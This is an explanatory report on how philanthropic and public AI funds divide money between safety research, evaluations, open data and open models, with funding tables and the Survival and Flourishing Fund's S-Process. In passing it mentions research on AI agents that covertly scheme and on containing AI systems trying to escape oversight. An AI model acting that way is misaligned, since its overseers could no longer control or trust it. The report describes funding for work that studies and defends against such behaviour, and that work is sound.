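# Do philanthropic and public-interest AI funds shift the balance between safety and capabilities?

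## What do public-interest AI funds pay for, and what is the safety-capabilities balance?

Public-interest AI funds are foundations, pooled donor funds and government programmes that fund AI work meant to benefit the public rather than earn a return. They pay for open datasets, open models, tools for testing AI systems, and safety research. Companies finance most AI development, and philanthropy contributes far less. That gap may narrow somewhat as more of the money made from AI is given to charity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

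Capabilities are what AI systems can do, along with the research that enables them to do more. The safety-capabilities balance is how well safety knowledge and safeguards keep up with capabilities. Much of what public-interest funds support can advance both safety and capabilities. Researchers can search an open dataset for bias, but companies can also use it to train stronger models. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. People dispute whether public-interest money improves the balance, partly because they measure it differently and partly because funders disagree about what safety is.

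### Funders and grants

Private foundations give from their own endowments and answer to their own boards. In *Technology in the Public Interest*, the MacArthur Foundation describes grants for research, policy development and networks of people who use AI in high-stakes work. Pooled donor funds combine money from several givers. One such fund is Humanity AI, founded by ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla. Its first grantees include the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that works on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Public programmes spend tax money, usually through research agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

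Governments, technology companies and foundations launched Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with the MacArthur Foundation as a founding partner. MacArthur's money can reach AI projects either directly or through Humanity AI or Current AI, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one funder.

The grants fall into roughly four groups. Dataset grants pay people to collect, clean or publish material that others can use to train or test AI. One public example is NSF's current call for proposals, *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery*. Current AI also plans to widen access to local datasets in media, healthcare and education. Grants for open models support developers who publish their systems for others to use. In June 2026 the Sentient Foundation started a programme for people building open-source artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that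 could match humans across most intellectual work. The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026) reports that a few well-funded companies hold the most powerful models, while open projects have often struggled to raise comparable money.

Evaluation grants pay for tests of what an AI system can do or is inclined to do. A benchmark is a standard evaluation that many people can reuse. In spring 2026, a British research hub on generative AI made one of its *Dataset Challenge & Creations Projects* awards to a benchmark of how well AI systems interpret surveillance imagery and reason about collision risks in orbit, where trackers follow more than 40,000 objects. This award is both a dataset grant and an evaluation grant. Such overlaps are common, so the four groups are approximate.

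The safety paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) acknowledges an NSF fellowship and an Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) fellowship that supported Dan Hendrycks. The paper is a guide to analysing existential risk from AI, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and contains an early statement of the safety-capabilities balance.

### Open models, and what a grant adds

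AI models described as "open" vary widely in what they disclose. An open-weight model lets anyone download, run and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI explains in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that researchers who have only the weights can observe a finished system from outside, but cannot trace how its training data shaped its cultural assumptions or audit how fairly that data represents different populations. The relevant danger of either kind of release is its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow.

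Additionality is the share of a grant's result that would not have happened without the grant. If a university would have built a benchmark anyway with other money, a foundation grant for it has little additionality. Crowding out occurs when others cut their own spending because a grant now covers the cost. For example, a frontier developer (one of the companies that build the most capable models) might shrink its testing budget once a charity offers free tests. A spillover is an effect of a grant on work it was not meant to advance, such as when safety research also makes models more useful.

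Economic reasoning gives some grounds to expect that much of the safety work these funds support would not happen otherwise. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen explain Coefficient Giving's view that lower catastrophic risk is a public good, that companies cannot charge for most of its benefits, and that competition tempts them to cut corners. But commercial incentives to improve capabilities are very strong, so a grant that accidentally advances a capability may do little harm where companies are already spending heavily on it, because someone would soon have made the same advance anyway.

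Berger and Oehlsen also give examples of safety and capability helping each other. Better safety has been a large part of progress in self-driving cars, and cheap high-speed DNA sequencing made it feasible to screen wastewater for new pathogens. These examples do not show how often this happens in AI, or which side gains more when it does.

### Three readings of the balance

The simplest way to define the safety-capabilities balance is as a ratio of effort, meaning the money, researchers or computing power devoted to safety divided by the same resources devoted to capabilities. Funders can raise this ratio directly, for example with a grant that moves ten researchers into safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives developers reason to put most human and AI labour into capabilities, which would lower the ratio. But the ratio measures only inputs, so it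 counts a wasted safety project the same as a successful one. It also depends on labels that recipients have an interest in applying too broadly.

Hendrycks and Mazeika judge the balance by results, meaning how safe a system is at a given level of general capability. They compare an existing model with two possible successors. The first scores higher on a safety measure and has the same general capability, while the second scores higher on both. Only the first clearly improves the balance. The second may be safer or more dangerous overall, because a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes and also do more damage. They call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality", a spillover in the sense above.

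Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. Image-recognition models that score higher on ImageNet, a standard accuracy benchmark, also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher who only raises accuracy will therefore report a safety gain that would have happened anyway. Some methods improve anomaly detection more than the gain in accuracy would predict, and these count as real safety improvements. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to report changes in both the safety measure and some measure of general capability.

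The test works well for image classifiers, where the two quantities are easy to separate, but it is harder to apply to language models. Truthfulness, one of the paper's examples, combines accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty, and work on accuracy advances capabilities. Training on users' preferences also advances capabilities, since users prefer smarter models.

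A third reading of the balance adds timing. It is how much safety work is finished by the time a dangerous capability arrives, which might be called readiness at arrival. *Against racing to AGI* makes this precise with a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, safety research extends a "safety range", roughly the span of capability that people can develop and use safely, while general AI research moves the "capability frontier". Risk evaluation tracks both, and developers need to hold back when the frontier is about to leave the safety range. Knowing about the danger is much less useful if nobody is able to hold back, so the value of a fund's evaluation grant depends a good deal on whether anyone will act on a bad result.

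*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, gives two reasons to go slowly. People learn how dangerous the technology is, and they gain time to build safeguards. The model allows for safeguards becoming harder to build as the technology spreads. More money cannot always make up for lost time, because some research has to wait for earlier research. Automation may not make up for it either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI systems doing AI research may speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure, and that laws and institutions may not speed up at all.

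The same grant can improve the balance on one reading and worsen it on another. Suppose a foundation pays for a method that makes AI assistants more honest and, as a side effect, much more popular. The grant raises both the effort ratio and safety at a given level of capability. But if the extra revenue funds faster development, dangerous capabilities may arrive before other safety work is ready. A general slowdown, by contrast, could improve readiness without changing the effort ratio.

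### Differential progress

Much safety philanthropy is based on differential progress, which means speeding up protective work relative to the work that creates the danger. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) starts from the premise that a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably get built whatever governments do, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and, potentially, in which order. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

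In his paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that it was dangerous, but that humanity would have to face those dangers at some point, and that an early superintelligence could help defend against destructive nanotechnology.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon then widened the idea to include philosophical and scientific problems, calling it "differential intellectual progress," according to the research group Convergence Analysis. Applied to AI, it meant that work on safety should outpace work on capability. Convergence Analysis proposed "differential progress" as the broadest term, which also covers political and social changes.

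Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the principle into the academic literature on responsible innovation and explicitly addressed it to government research agencies and philanthropic funders. They recommend considering a whole portfolio of technologies and advancing three protective types. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines against a class of pathogens, reduce the harm without changing the technology itself. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal. Philanthropy has also supported work on the idea. Sandbrink and colleagues disclose in their summary, *Differential technology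 development preprint on the concept*, that Open Philanthropy funded Jonas Sandbrink's doctoral research.

According to Sandberg, the approach suits philanthropy because a protective project needs only one willing funder, whereas a ban on a dangerous technology fails if one party defects. But a single funder can also support a harmful project by mistake. If ten funders judge an open model too risky to support and an eleventh disagrees, the model still comes out. Sandberg also finds that the approach works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, which is in tension with his confidence that the principle clearly favours AI safety methods.

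The weak point in favoring protective work over dangerous work is telling them apart. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks defensive but might have made an American first strike more likely. He suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether such labels simply follow the fears of the day. Funders already make decisions based on these labels, so misclassification has consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that defensive technology can suffice on its own, since it would have to work in every domain where AI could help cause mass harm.

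### Openness as a safety measure

Many public-interest funders see the main dangers of AI as concentrated power, bias and lost accountability, all of which are already present. Humanity AI's *Who Controls AI?* frames the issue as who gets to shape the changes that AI brings. The European AI & Society Fund writes about winning back control over technology in *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. When Humanity AI began, the head of the Mozilla Foundation called for systems that are "open by design", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit 500 million to curb AI developers influence*.

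On this view, openness is itself a safeguard, because auditors can inspect an open model and users can switch to it. Landay argues that closed models let a handful of firms decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values built in, and that outsiders may have no way to detect the models' failures. Humanity AI (2026) has written a preference for openness into a call for community-led projects, which gives priority to open-weight or open-source models over closed ones where a project relies on AI.

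The two conceptions of safety collide over spread. Bostrom's reasoning treats wide availability as the point after which control becomes extremely hard, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. Landay treats narrow availability as the hazard. He also credits published research with nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI, and wants more of it, so part of what he counts as a benefit of openness is exactly the faster progress in capabilities that worries the other side. (He would give universities the job of building fully open systems, and he works at one.)

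Few funders belong wholly to one school. MacArthur lists safety and security among its priorities, alongside human rights and equity. Berger and Oehlsen, whose main concern is catastrophe, also count misuse of AI by authoritarian regimes among their concerns. The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants AI that is "safe, open, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which works for users' control of their data. How far these aims conflict in a particular grant depends largely on marginal risk. If an open release adds almost nothing to what people can already do, a funder worried about catastrophe has little reason to object. But a release that gives everyone a dangerous new ability creates a risk that no later grant can undo, even though it also improves accountability.

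## Where has the money gone so far?

Most of the money in public records of AI safety grants comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, and pays for safety research and for training people to do it. The OpenAI Foundation has put more than $125 million into open datasets, but those datasets are for medical research. The largest sums in the news, such as the foundation's $25 billion, are promises to spend money in future years.

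Funders report money at different stages. A pledge is the amount a funder intends to give, often over several years and before it has chosen any recipients. An approved grant is a sum assigned to a particular recipient, and a payment is money the recipient has received. Funders use "commitment" for both pledges and approved grants, so a headline total may refer to either. A funder may also count a three-year grant in full in the year it approves the grant, long before it pays the last instalment.

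### Coefficient Giving and the other safety funders

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other work that brings people into the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

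A few very large grants account for much of this growth. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, will receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. An institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety has an initial $10 million. These four grants total at least $308 million, though some of the money will arrive only in later years.

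The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the charitable funding platform Manifund, gives figures for thirteen funders. Some of the 2026 figures are much more reliable than others, so the table shows the basis for each.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI safety only) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
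| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, which also covers its other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communication |
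| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Estimates and extrapolations |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The second total is much less certain than the first because it mixes approved grants with targets and upper limits. Both totals may count some money twice. For example, Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the table's four smaller funders.

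Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. Funding is even more concentrated by donor, because Coefficient's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and part of the first Lightcone Commons round. A mistake by a few people about what counts as safety could therefore affect much of the field.

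The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for wealthy donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn. It recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63 million across 115 grants in the 2026 main round. Recommendations can change before donors pay them. The 2026 total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the fund published it, and the fund publicly withdrew one recommendation over the recipient's public statements. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, data-centre certification and off-switches, so part of this money supports efforts to restrict AI rather than research on making it safe.

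Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other donors on where to give. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. A separate figure of $75 million covers all its causes. Most of the money belongs to the donors it advises, so the same grant can appear under both Longview's name and the donor's.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. It supported another 21 projects in early 2026 but did not publish the total amount. Manifund describes the foundation's wider AI portfolio as more focused on beneficial uses of AI and on accelerating capabilities. A total for all of Schmidt's AI giving would therefore include money for both safety and capabilities.

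The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, is much smaller. It started in October 2023 with "$10 million+" and gave more than $5 million of that to one group of 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Among them, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning they covertly pursue their own aims, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats. The fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and, according to Manifund, now appears to be winding down.

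### From pledge to payment

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a wider gap between its wealth and its grants than any other funder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. Its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity. The foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations. In 2024, it gave $7.6 million in 22 grants, according to Grantable, a site that compiles charities' tax filings.

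The 2025 grants had little to do with AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that in December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million, nearly all of the $41 million, to 208 community organisations across the United States. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a second round of $50 million for 163 nonprofits, including a legal aid office, local newsrooms and a jazz workshop. Recipients may spend the money as they like while they explore how AI could help their work. None of these grants clearly fits any of the four kinds of grant.

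The much larger sums began as pledges. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the foundation's chair, Taylor, said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Some of that would count towards an earlier $25 billion commitment, with no end date, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", the foundation's name for preparing society for the risks of AI.

The foundation then announced several programmes:

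- In April it announced $100 million for life sciences, with Alzheimer's disease as the first target.
- In June it added $250 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to the newsletter Sources.
- The head of the resilience programme, Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, said the same month that the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants.
- In September it announced more than $125 million for public health data.

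Manifund cites a late-September report by Inside Philanthropy, when the foundation had announced $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the approved amount. In December, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, put approvals over the previous eight months at $1 billion and payments at several hundred million. The foundation appears to have reached its one-year goal early, because the goal counts approvals rather than payments.

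Even $1 billion in approvals is only 4% of the $25 billion, and the share is actually lower because the jobs and community grants fall outside that commitment. The amount for AI safety is even harder to determine. Zaremba's programme covers defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is therefore based on broad statements of intent rather than a record of grants.

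When Current AI launched, Fortune (2025) reported an initial endowment of $400 million from the French government, the AI Collaborative (part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy) and other backers. Google and Salesforce joined as "core partners". Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, so it began with 16% of its target. The $400 million is funding for Current AI rather than grants it has made, so adding it to the backers' own totals or to Current AI's later grants would count the same money twice.

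Humanity AI launched in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years, according to *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026). Its first pooled grants came in May 2026 and totalled $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that brings people together in public libraries to discuss how communities can influence AI. Griffin counts twelve grants of $500,000, but Humanity AI's own list has ten. The fund set aside another $10 million for an open call, announced in September, for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts. Together, the two sums are less than 4% of the pledge.

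| Fund | Pledged or sought | Approved | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25B with no end date; at least $1B in the first year | $1B in the eight months to December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars |
| Current AI | $2.5B sought over five years; $400M committed at launch | — | — |
| Humanity AI | $500M over five years | $8M, with $10M more set aside | — |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10M | More than $5M in one group of 11 grants | Most of the fund by the end of 2025 |

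Dashes mark missing figures.

### Public programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer gives, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million is tax money. It is also unclear how much the companies' contributions added to total spending on alignment research, since they might otherwise have spent the same sums on their own alignment work.

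British research on the safety and security of AI agents is also due to receive a much larger gift in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. That figure depends on the price NVIDIA puts on access to the computers.

In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and NSF jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Awards in its second cycle are worth about $1.5 million each and last one year. The US government has also given the research institute Ai2 a grant for open models.

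Some calls for proposals combine money from all these sources. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British public research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Each funder may list the same grant in its own accounts.

### Shares of the four kinds

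Safety research receives the most money. It is the main purpose of the Alignment Project and of Schmidt's $10 million, and a large part of what Coefficient funds. Its exact share cannot be calculated, because Coefficient's published totals combine technical research with security and fieldbuilding. Longview does not break down its total by type of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its main round into tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, which do not correspond to the four kinds.

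Judging by individual grants, evaluation comes next among the safety funders. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI is the largest example, though the money also pays for economic research. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on testing AI agents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another's systems for security risks before release. Taylor also lists support for independent testing among the OpenAI Foundation's aims.

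Most of the recorded funding for open datasets comes from the OpenAI Foundation. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the first grants, worth more than $125 million. OpenADMET will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes drug molecules, and will run benchmarks and blinded competitions for AI models that predict these processes. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private. The University of North Carolina will measure hundreds of tumours to build a dataset for training and testing models that design personal cancer vaccines.

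These grants are meant to advance capabilities. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to come from combining new models with more observations of the world. They also argue that some valuable datasets may never exist without grants like these, because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. If they are right, the grants have high additionality and a large effect on what AI can do in biology. The $125 million is about the size of the foundation's whole resilience programme in June.

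There is less evidence of funding for open models than for the other three areas. The clearest cases are the Sentient Foundation's $42 million programme and the American grant to Ai2. Other funders support open software without paying anyone to build a general AI model. For example, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made $75.8 million in grants for public-purpose AI in 2025, including one to help spread open-source tools for modelling the ocean. Humanity AI prefers open models, but its first grants went mostly to policy research, journalism, education and public participation.

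### What the databases miss

Manifund also runs Trace, a public grants database launched in August 2026. At launch it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, more than 4,500 grants and more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November the total had reached $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. Manifund adds older grants and new sources as well as recent awards, so the extra $700 million does not measure growth in giving over those months.

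Some of the total is guesswork, because Manifund enters a best guess, labelled as such in Trace, where a funder does not report its donations. For example, Trace credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with $47 million over its lifetime but itemises only 9% of that. Trace estimates the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund forecasts $40 million in its own bulletin.

AI assigns most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Trace imports all of some funders' grants, including many for animal welfare, so a wrong label could move a grant into or out of the AI safety total. Even a correct label gives only the cause, so grants for a benchmark and for alignment theory can have the same label.

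Trace also covers only part of public-interest funding. Its sources include the UK AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, but not Humanity AI, Current AI or NSF. Funders concerned mainly with accountability and concentrated power are therefore likely to be under-represented in it. A reader who assumed that Trace covered the whole field would conclude that nearly all funders share Coefficient's view of the danger.

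The most serious omissions are large grants that funders have announced but not entered in their public lists. Coefficient's list lacks the $160 million for Resolution, the Redwood grant and the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute. In mid-October, the two Coefficient funds that Manifund counts showed about $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Smaller funders' records also have gaps. The public database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million.

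Coefficient's total for 2025 appears as both $351 million and $409 million because the figures cover different things. The $351 million is Coefficient's own count of what it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the public lists of two funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the GCR Opportunities Fund ($85 million). "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI.

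The $409 million may thus include work unrelated to AI, but it leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published. Manifund points out that such grants must exist, because $351 million is more than the main AI fund's entire public list. The $409 million figure also changes over time. The GCR fund's total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. Coefficient's own series of $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion is a safer guide to year-to-year growth, because one organisation counted the same three lines of work each time.

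### The scale of the industry

All these sums are small compared with the companies whose work they are meant to balance. The tax filing values the OpenAI Foundation's main shareholding at $140.2 billion, and OpenAI has said this is about 26% of the company, so the whole company was worth roughly $540 billion at the end of 2025. The total that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 is about a third of 1% of that.

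This comparison is between a year of giving and the value of a company, so it gives only a sense of scale. To calculate the effort ratio, we would need the annual spending of all frontier developers, split between safety and capabilities. Some of that spending would count as safety, since AI companies already invest substantial resources in the safety of their models, according to OpenAI co-founder Zaremba. NVIDIA's gift of computing power, worth $50 million a year, would be among the larger entries in Manifund's table.

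Philanthropy on this scale can do little to change how much is spent on capabilities, but it can matter a great deal in work that companies neglect. There, $35 million a year is enough to expand an established laboratory such as Redwood.

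## How do funds choose between open data, open models, evaluation tools and safety research?

Coefficient Giving looks for work that companies neglect, which leads it mostly to safety research and evaluation. Current AI looks for open alternatives to what companies sell, so it mostly funds open data and open tools. The Survival and Flourishing Fund looks for projects that at least one of its evaluators is eager to back, so its choices depend on who it picks as evaluators each year.

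### Coefficient's search for market failures

Coefficient first asks what valuable things markets and governments fail to supply. Berger and Oehlsen cite weight-loss drugs as a market that works, because large drug companies expected profits and invested heavily. Their example of a market failure is solar power in the early 2000s, when research promised high returns to society but low returns to any one investor.

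In AI, Coefficient leaves the underlying models to companies, which already have strong reasons to improve them. Companies have less incentive to develop uses of AI that help people with little buying power, so Coefficient has funded the Nobel laureate David Baker, whose laboratory uses AI to design proteins for vaccines and for neutralising snake venom. The rule allows grants that extend what AI can do if the market would not pay for them. But Berger and Oehlsen consider the neglect of safety and security the most serious failure, and most of Coefficient's AI money goes to those two areas.

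Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the organisation's safety grants into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility grants help outsiders see what AI systems can do. They include the benchmarks Cybench, for hacking skills, and LAB-Bench, for biology, which testers now use on frontier models before release. Safeguard grants pay for protective research such as Redwood's, and capacity grants train people. None of the examples is an open training dataset or a general-purpose open model. Coefficient does pay for public data about AI, such as Epoch AI's figures on computing power and model trends, because companies have little reason to publish them.

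Coefficient favoured some areas of safety research over others in its 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. It starred eight as favourites, including tests of whether people could contain AI systems that were trying to escape oversight. It set a stricter standard for proposals in three areas, including the design of new language models that are easier to understand.

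Applicants to Open Philanthropy first sent a 300-word summary. Staff asked promising applicants to describe their plans, organisation, timeline and budget. They then decided on small grants after a short video call, and on larger ones after a longer discussion of their doubts. Most grants were expected to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research areas leaned towards those its evaluators already knew, so staff expertise shaped the choice alongside any judgement about which areas were neglected.

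Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through calls like this, according to Manifund. Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sometimes turns down opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. The staff then recommend them to other donors.

### Rules that favour openness

Current AI objects that the market leaves people dependent on a few companies' products. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants a "public option" for AI that anyone can use for free, like the World Wide Web, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Its intended users include speakers of languages that today's AI barely handles.

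Current AI organizes its work around three themes: data, openness and accountability. The data theme covers its plans for local datasets, and openness includes investment in open-source tools and infrastructure, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Evaluation tools would fit best under accountability. Applicants can learn from these themes what kinds of work Current AI favors, but not how it would choose between a dataset and an auditing tool.

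The Sentient Foundation goes further in opposing corporate control, and combines grants to open-source builders with investments on terms that favour founders, as The Next Web reports.

Humanity AI first considers who leads a project. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) defines community-led work as work whose goals and approach come from the people most affected by the technology. Only American nonprofits may apply. The fund prioritizes open models but does not require them, so a project built on a closed model can still win a grant. This preference applies to the models grantees work with and does not by itself oblige them to publish anything.

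The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, is stricter and requires grantees in its 2026 call to open-source all the work it funds, according to Manifund. The call responds to a worry, described in the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, that concentrated computing power, talent and decision-making could undermine both innovation and safety. The institute funds locally owned computing, work on coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science such as automated nanotechnology. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000.

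Foresight also judges applications by how far they reduce existential risk from AI, and it favours projects that can show results within one to three years. The open-source condition could work against reducing risk. A tool that draws dangerous abilities out of a model may help testers find problems, but publishing it would make it available to everyone.

Some openness conditions have nothing to do with safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia may have to make stricter commitments to open-source development, so that its grants comply with American charity law and norms. The OpenAI Foundation's community fund sets no such condition, and its grantees may choose any AI tool or none.

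### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no fixed ranking of the four kinds of grant. It gives the judgement to a changing group of part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, and uses software to combine their opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named this method the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process", because funders can simulate the results of trusting different recommenders to different degrees. It works as follows:

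1. An applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, a fast grant from one of about 40 trusted people who each control a budget. Anyone who receives one is guaranteed a place in the round.
2. Recommenders skim the applications and investigate some of them. For each one they want to fund, they draw a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and reaches zero where they think more money would be useless.
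3. Recommenders discuss their evaluations, voting on which topics to take first, and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much each should have to give away.
5. The software distributes the money in small steps. At each step it picks the recommender whom the funder then values most, and gives the money to the application that this recommender then values most.
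6. The funder makes final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender has $800,000 for two projects. She values the first dollar to project A at 10 points and the first dollar to project B at 5, and for each project the value of another dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. A gets the first $500,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 5 points. The software then divides the remaining $300,000 so that the next dollar is worth the same to either project, which brings A to $600,000 and B to $200,000.

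The S-Process is designed to favour a project that one recommender is excited about over one that everybody mildly likes. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group. Freedom Track recommenders supplied $1,561,000 of this, Main Track recommenders $46,000, and Fairness Track recommenders nothing.

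The fund partly remedies this with the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that averages everyone's curves and so rewards broad support. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group, but it controlled only about a tenth of the money in 2025 and a sixth in 2026.

The process can also produce a very different mix of grants from the one the fund planned. The fund expected its Freedom Track recommenders, whose theme is avoiding concentrated authority, to give out $2 million to $4 million in both 2025 and 2026, but they gave out $14 million the first year and $31 million the second. Much of the 2025 money went to projects outside their theme, because recommenders may fund applications from any track.

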